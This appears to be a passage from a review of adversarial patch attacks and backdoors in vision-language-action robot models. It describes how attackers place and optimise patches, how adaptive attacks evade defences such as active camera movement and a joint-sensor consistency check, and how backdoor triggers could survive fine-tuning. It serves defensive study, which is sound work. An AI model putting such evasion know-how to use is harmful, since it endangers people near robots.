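The attacker can also move the patch to choose which part of a task to disrupt. In six of the Long tasks, the robot has to move two objects in turn. Liu and colleagues placed the patch under the second object without changing the patch's pattern, and ran each version of the attack 300 times across the five models. With one version, the robots completed the whole task in only 10 runs, but they still moved the first object correctly in 87% of the failed runs. With the other version, they completed the task in 7 runs and moved the first object correctly in 90% of the failures.

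During that first part of the task, the patch was already on the table but not under the object the robot was handling. This fits the placement results. A flat patch usually needs more than to be somewhere in the scene, and it has most of its effect once the robot moves on to the object above it. An attacker who controls the patch's location can therefore narrow *V* to the views around one object.

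The claim that the attacker can select an object needs two further tests. The first is a random patch under the second object, because any strange square there might have stopped many of the robots without optimisation. The second is an optimised patch under the first object. The experiment only placed one under the second, and a robot that does things in order will often finish the first part of a task before it fails, whatever the cause. It would be much better evidence of control if a patch under the first object stopped the robot from moving that object but left it able to move the second.

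The gain over earlier patches also depends on the model. The researchers adapted four earlier attacks to FastWAM and gave them the same size and placement as the new patch. DRIFT, by Tae and Lee, was the strongest of the four on most of the models and left average success rates between 35% and 56%. The new patch lowered success rates by a further 6 to 19 points. Liu and colleagues also printed their patches and report that they disrupted a real robot, but the main paper describes those trials only in words, so the measured evidence comes from simulation.

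### A patch that keeps facing the camera

An attacker can also avoid the viewpoint problem by choosing a robot whose camera doesn't move. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) printed an 18 cm square patch and fixed it to a rigid support in the robot's workspace, roughly facing an overhead camera. The success rate of the arm, which was controlled by OpenVLA, fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between two bowls. Each figure comes from 50 trials.

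The patch appeared in the camera image at nearly the same size and angle throughout, except when the arm may have covered it, so it never had to work when viewed from the side. It did have to keep its effect while the arm and the objects moved around it.

A fixed camera also helps an attacker who can watch only the start of a task. Wang and colleagues optimised their patch on the first few frames of a simulated run and then tested it on the rest. The failure rate across the four groups of tasks averaged 81.0% with 30 frames and about 59% with 10. Blurring or compressing the images barely changed the 30-frame result. The arm moves in later frames, but the patch stays in the same place in the image, so a short sample shows the attacker how the patch will appear in the rest.

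These simulated rates are hard to interpret. The study defines attack success as the share of all runs that fail, yet it reports only 12.0% for one rival attack on the Long tasks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed 45.4% of those tasks with no attack. Either the robot did far better in one study than the other, or the two studies count failures differently.

The physical trials measured a baseline but did not test a random patch. On FastWAM, a random patch under the object left about 65% of the usual successes. If a random print had the same effect here, the arm would still succeed in 47% and 38% of trials on the two tasks, far more than the measured 12% and 8%. But OpenVLA is more fragile. When Fei and colleagues changed only the textures of the table and the surrounding scene, its success rate fell from 76.5% to 25.3%. A proportional drop here would leave the arm at 24% and 19%,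 not far above the measured rates. A random print would probably do less damage than that, because one board is a smaller change than new textures across a whole scene. Repeating the 50 trials with random colours on the same board would measure the effect of a random print directly.

Tae and Lee's digital gripper patch, which also stays in the same place in the wrist camera's image, made a π0 robot fail at essentially all of its tasks. When Liu and colleagues adapted the method to FastWAM and put their patch under an object, π0 still completed about 35% of its tasks. The two patches were made for different models, so the change of view can explain only part of the gap.

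## Moving the camera as a defence

In 2017 Lu and colleagues expected a car's ordinary movement to protect it from altered signs. A robot can also move just to get a better look, for example by checking a suspicious object from the side before acting on it.

Moving the camera works as a defence only if the attack fails from some viewpoints, the robot can reach those viewpoints safely, and it can tell which images to trust. Simulations give good evidence that the defence works against patches covering one side of an object, but extra views could make a backdoor attack more likely to succeed.

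### Choosing where to look next

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, built a system called EAD with two parts. A perception model combines the images taken so far into a running summary of the scene, and a policy model uses the summary to decide how to turn the camera. Let *o*ₜ be the image at step *t*, *b*ₜ the summary, *ŷ*ₜ the system's current answer and *a*ₜ the camera movement. Each step computes

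(*ŷ*ₜ, *b*ₜ) = *f*(*o*ₜ, *b*ₜ₋₁), then *a*ₜ = π(*b*ₜ).

The system does this four times and gives its final answer. Ideally, each movement leads to the image that most reduces uncertainty about the correct answer *y*, which means maximising

*H*(*y* | *b*ₜ₋₁) − *H*(*y* | *b*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one answer is possible. EAD never calculates this difference. Wu and colleagues train both parts to give correct answers despite patches of random noise, and they argue mathematically that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a closely related form of training produces this rule.

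The rule looks only one step ahead, so the camera can keep returning to views it has already tried. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, replaced it with reinforcement learning over up to 16 steps. If *L*ₜ is the error of the answer after step *t*, their system, REIN-EAD, receives the reward

*r*ₜ = *L*ₜ₋₁ − γ·*L*ₜ,

where γ is slightly below 1 and discounts later results. Over *n* steps, the discounted rewards add up to *L*₀ − γⁿ·*L*ₙ, so only the first and last errors matter. Suppose the error goes from 2.0 to 2.5 and then to 0.5. A rule that looks one step ahead would avoid the first movement because it makes the answer worse. Ignoring the discount, REIN-EAD receives −0.5 and then 2.0, so it can learn to pass through a poor view to reach a good one.

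### How much movement helps

The researchers tested both systems on face recognition, using simulated heads wearing patterned glasses. The attacker wants the system to mistake the wearer for a particular other person (impersonation) or to fail to recognise the wearer (dodging). The table shows how often impersonation succeeded on 100 pairs of faces as the researchers added each part of EAD. The multi-view attack optimises the pattern over viewpoints up to 15° from the front.

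| System | Single-view attack | Multi-view attack |
|---|---|---|
| One image, no defence | 100% | 98% |
| Random movement, results pooled | 4% | 77% |
| Random movement, learned combination | 18% | 31% |
| Learned movement and combination | 3% | 11% |
| Same, also trained with noise patches | 4% | 7% |

Moving the camera randomly stopped most single-view attacks but did little against a pattern made for several views. An attack that allowed only for changes such as rotation and lighting succeeded 5% of the time against random movement. Preparing a pattern for changes to a flat picture therefore doesn't prepare it for a camera that moves around it.

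The biggest drop for the multi-view attack, from 77% to 31%, came from learning to combine the images while movement was still random. Learning where to move removed another 20 percentage points. But the attacker had optimised the pattern against the ordinary face recogniser, and the learned combination is a different model, so poor transfer between models may explain part of the first drop.

The defence did not reduce normal accuracy, which was 88.9% without it, 90.5% with EAD and 89.0% with the newer REIN-EAD. REIN-EAD was no better than EAD against the multi-view attack, which succeeded at impersonation 7.4% of the time against REIN-EAD and 7.2% against EAD, and at dodging 13.5% and 13.7% of the time. The main practical gain from reinforcement learning is that REIN-EAD can train in simulators that don't provide the gradients EAD needs for training.

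REIN-EAD was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator. Patches on the sides of vehicles cut an ordinary detector's score from 81 to between 28 and 39 on a scale of 0 to 100, while REIN-EAD scored 82 to 83 with the patches present. In an earlier CARLA test, patches on billboards cut an ordinary detector's score from 46.6 to between 31 and 34, and EAD brought it back to about 39, recovering only about half of the loss. The two tests used different detectors and scenes, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the new training method.

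### Finding a side without the pattern

A robot can also defeat a patch by moving until the patch is out of view. Yang and colleagues prevented this in the face tests by limiting the camera to about 20° on either side and 14° up or down. But in a test with 3D models of everyday objects, they let the camera go 90° to either side or directly overhead. The attacker fitted a patch to the object's surface, covering 20% of the object's bounding box as seen from the front, and optimised it over the camera's whole range. The patch fooled an ordinary classifier 96.2% of the time and REIN-EAD 4.3%.

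REIN-EAD may have succeeded partly by moving the camera to view a side with no pattern. That is a good defence for a robot, but it can't work against an object with a pattern on every side. Yang and colleagues did not test such objects. In the wrist-camera tests by Lee and colleagues, solid textured objects kept some of their effect even from the steepest views.

### Reaching another view safely

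In these simulations, the camera circles a stationary object at a fixed distance with nothing in its way. A real robot has to deal with walls and furniture, and with the trap views and unreachable sectors that *PInVerify* describes. It also needs time to move. If each movement takes half a second, 16 movements take eight seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 110 m. A household robot can usually wait that long, but a robot with a wrist camera has to move its arm to get each new view, and the arm might knock something over.

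The robot's model must also work from the new view. OpenVLA almost always failed when Fei and colleagues moved its camera, so for that model, moving the camera to avoid a patch could do more harm than the patch. A separate recognition system could identify the object from another angle before the camera returned to its usual position, but the patch would then be back in view while the robot acted.

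### Knowing which view to trust

As with the stop signs, a majority vote fails if the attack works in most views, and adding images then makes a wrong result more likely. If the attack works in 70% of views and the views are independent, a majority vote is wrong 84% of the time with five images and 95% of the time with 15. If the attack works in 30% of views, the vote is wrong 16% of the time with five images and 5% with 15.

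An effective patch can make a model very sure of the wrong answer, so confidence is also an unreliable guide. With two possible labels, a model that gives the wrong one a probability of 99% has an entropy of 0.08 bits, while a model that gives the right one 70% has an entropy of 0.88 bits. A robot that looked only for certainty would prefer the image it misclassifies. When Yang and colleagues rewarded REIN-EAD for becoming more certain, whether or not it was right, the multi-view attack's success rate rose from about 7% to 11%, a small change in the direction they expected.

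The learned combination has no independent way to check an image. It was trained on patched examples with correct labels, so an attacker who knows the defence can look for a pattern that the training didn't cover. Wu and colleagues tried several such attacks on EAD. The most effective attack for dodging optimised the pattern over random camera movements and succeeded 22.1% of the time. A pattern designed to make the policy keep the camera still succeeded 16.8% of the time for dodging and 9.4% for impersonation.

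The true risk may be higher than measured. In the detailed results for REIN-EAD, attacks designed around the defence succeeded at most 4.2% of the time at impersonation and 8.2% at dodging, less often than the ordinary multi-view attack. An attacker who knows about the defence could always use the ordinary pattern, so the researchers probably didn't find the strongest patterns. Computing exact gradients through all 16 steps took more memory than they had. In the object test, an attack designed around the defence succeeded 29.0% of the time, almost seven times as often as the ordinary one.

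### Checking the image against the robot's joints

A robot can also check its vision against a sensor that a patch can't affect. Wang, Li and Xu use the robot's joint-position sensors for this in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026). They found that patches effective across many tasks usually disturb how the model perceives the robot itself. Some patches produce features like those of a second arm, while others suppress the features of the real one.

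The method uses the joint readings, the arm's known shape and the camera's known position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It then compares the features of each tile with typical features of the robot and of the background, and gives the tile a weight *wₖ* for how much it resembles the robot. The weights add up to 1. If *dₖ* is the distance from tile *k* to the nearest place where the arm should be, the mismatch is

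*D* = √(Σ *wₖ*·*dₖ*²), summed over all tiles.

*D* is zero if all the weight falls on the real arm, and about 32 pixels if 10% of the weight falls on a patch 100 pixels away. When *D* exceeds a threshold, the defence makes the model ignore the tiles that contribute most to the mismatch, except those where the arm should be.

Seven patches cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 0% and 10%, depending on the patch and group of tasks, and the defence raised it to between 42% and 75%. When there was no patch, OpenVLA averaged 68% with or without the defence. In a test where a real robot arm had to put a toy duck in a bowl, a patch reduced successes from 19 out of 20 trials to 5, and the defence raised them to 16.

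Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the check. They made two versions of an existing attack, one that preserved the robot's features and one that kept *D* low. The patches that evaded the check well did little more damage than random noise. This is encouraging, but they tested only variants of one attack, on one model and one group of tasks.

The check would not detect a textured bowl like those in Tex3D if it made an arm miss its grasp while the model still located the arm correctly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on how a model perceives particular objects could get past their defence. The check also depends on knowing the camera's position. If a knock turned the camera in the first section's example by 5°, the image would shift by about 17 pixels, and the arm would no longer appear where the calculation put it.

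### Suppressing a patch inside the model

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) looked for a feature inside a model that became active whenever a patch was present. Their defence reduces that feature only when a simple detector detects a patch in view. They tested it on the Long tasks with a digital patch that appeared three or ten times per run.

| Model and condition | No defence | Suppression after detection |
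|---|---|---|
| π0.5, patch appears 3 times | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| π0.5, patch appears 10 times | 26.0% | 32.4% |
| SmolVLA, patch appears 3 times | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| SmolVLA, patch appears 10 times | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| π0.5, no patch | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| SmolVLA, no patch | 41.4% | 36.6% |

These are success rates over 500 runs, and only the gain from 26.0% to 32.4% is too large to attribute easily to chance. The detector works fairly well, since it caught 82% to 85% of patched moments on π0.5 and raised false alarms in less than 1% of clean ones. The suppression works less well. When the researchers left it on all the time, π0.5's success rate without a patch fell to 35.2%, so the suppressed feature must also matter for ordinary tasks.

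A patch that appears and disappears roughly imitates an object passing through a moving camera's view, but the patch doesn't shrink or tilt as the object would. Horiba and colleagues leave unfamiliar attacks and physical robots to future work.

### Training the model to ignore patches

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, retrain the part of OpenVLA that processes images. Their method, SARF, uses the original model as a teacher. The teacher receives a clean image and the retrained copy receives a disturbed one. Training pushes the copy to produce features similar to the teacher's and to attend to the same places when it chooses a movement. Matching the teacher's attention matters most. Without it, the robot failed in 87.5% of Spatial tasks under the researchers' own patch attack, compared with 17.0% for the full method.

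Across all four groups of tasks, that attack made the original model fail every time and the retrained one 28.6% of the time. Retraining barely changed the failure rate without a patch, from 23.2% to 23.5%. It also helped against a patch that nobody had optimised, which raised the original model's average failure rate to 49.5% but the retrained model's only to 24.6%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the model less sensitive to anything unfamiliar.

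The 28.6% comes from a fairly demanding test, because the attacker optimised the patch again after the retraining. However, the patch was still designed to capture the model's attention, which SARF protects. An attacker with a different goal might do better, and Zhang and colleagues say that adaptive attacks from other researchers still need testing.

The study also tested a real robot arm while varying the camera's viewpoint and distance. A printed patch cut the arm's average success rate from 72% to 23%, and retraining the model raised it to 65%. The study doesn't report results for each angle, so the retrained model might still fail from a few views.

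| Defence | Changing viewpoints | Solid textured objects | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | Yes, in simulation | No | Yes |
| REIN-EAD | Yes, in simulation | Only patches fitted to part of an object | Yes |
| Joint check | No, only changes in lighting and background | No | Yes, using one attack |
| Internal suppression | No | No | No |
| SARF | Yes, on a real arm | No | Yes, using the same attack goal |

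### Extra looks and backdoors

Researchers designed and tested all five defences against adversarial patterns, not backdoors. Extra views make an attack more likely to succeed if the backdoor has to activate only once. If a trigger works in 10% of views and the views are independent, it activates the backdoor at least once in 34% of four-view inspections and 81% of 16-view inspections. The chance of false triggering increases with the number of views in the same way.

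The defence also depends on when the robot acts. If the robot combines all the images before acting, the normal views may outweigh one that activates the backdoor. The household agent in BEAT acts after every image, so a single sighting of the knife could start the attacker's plan. If a backdoor responds from almost every view, as Liu and colleagues intended with their mug, there may be no normal views to outweigh it.

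The other defences also have trouble with backdoors. SARF would probably preserve a backdoor in a downloaded model, because it uses that model as the teacher. Internal suppression needs examples of the attack to find the right feature, and a user who doesn't know the trigger has none. The joint check might detect a backdoor like BadVLA, which changes the image features drastically, but it would probably miss one that is triggered by a mug and doesn't change the robot's own features.

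Viewing objects from extra angles could still be useful before a robot goes into service. Someone testing a downloaded model could have the robot circle many household objects in an unoccupied room, where an activated backdoor would do little harm. The test would find the backdoor only if the trigger were among those objects.
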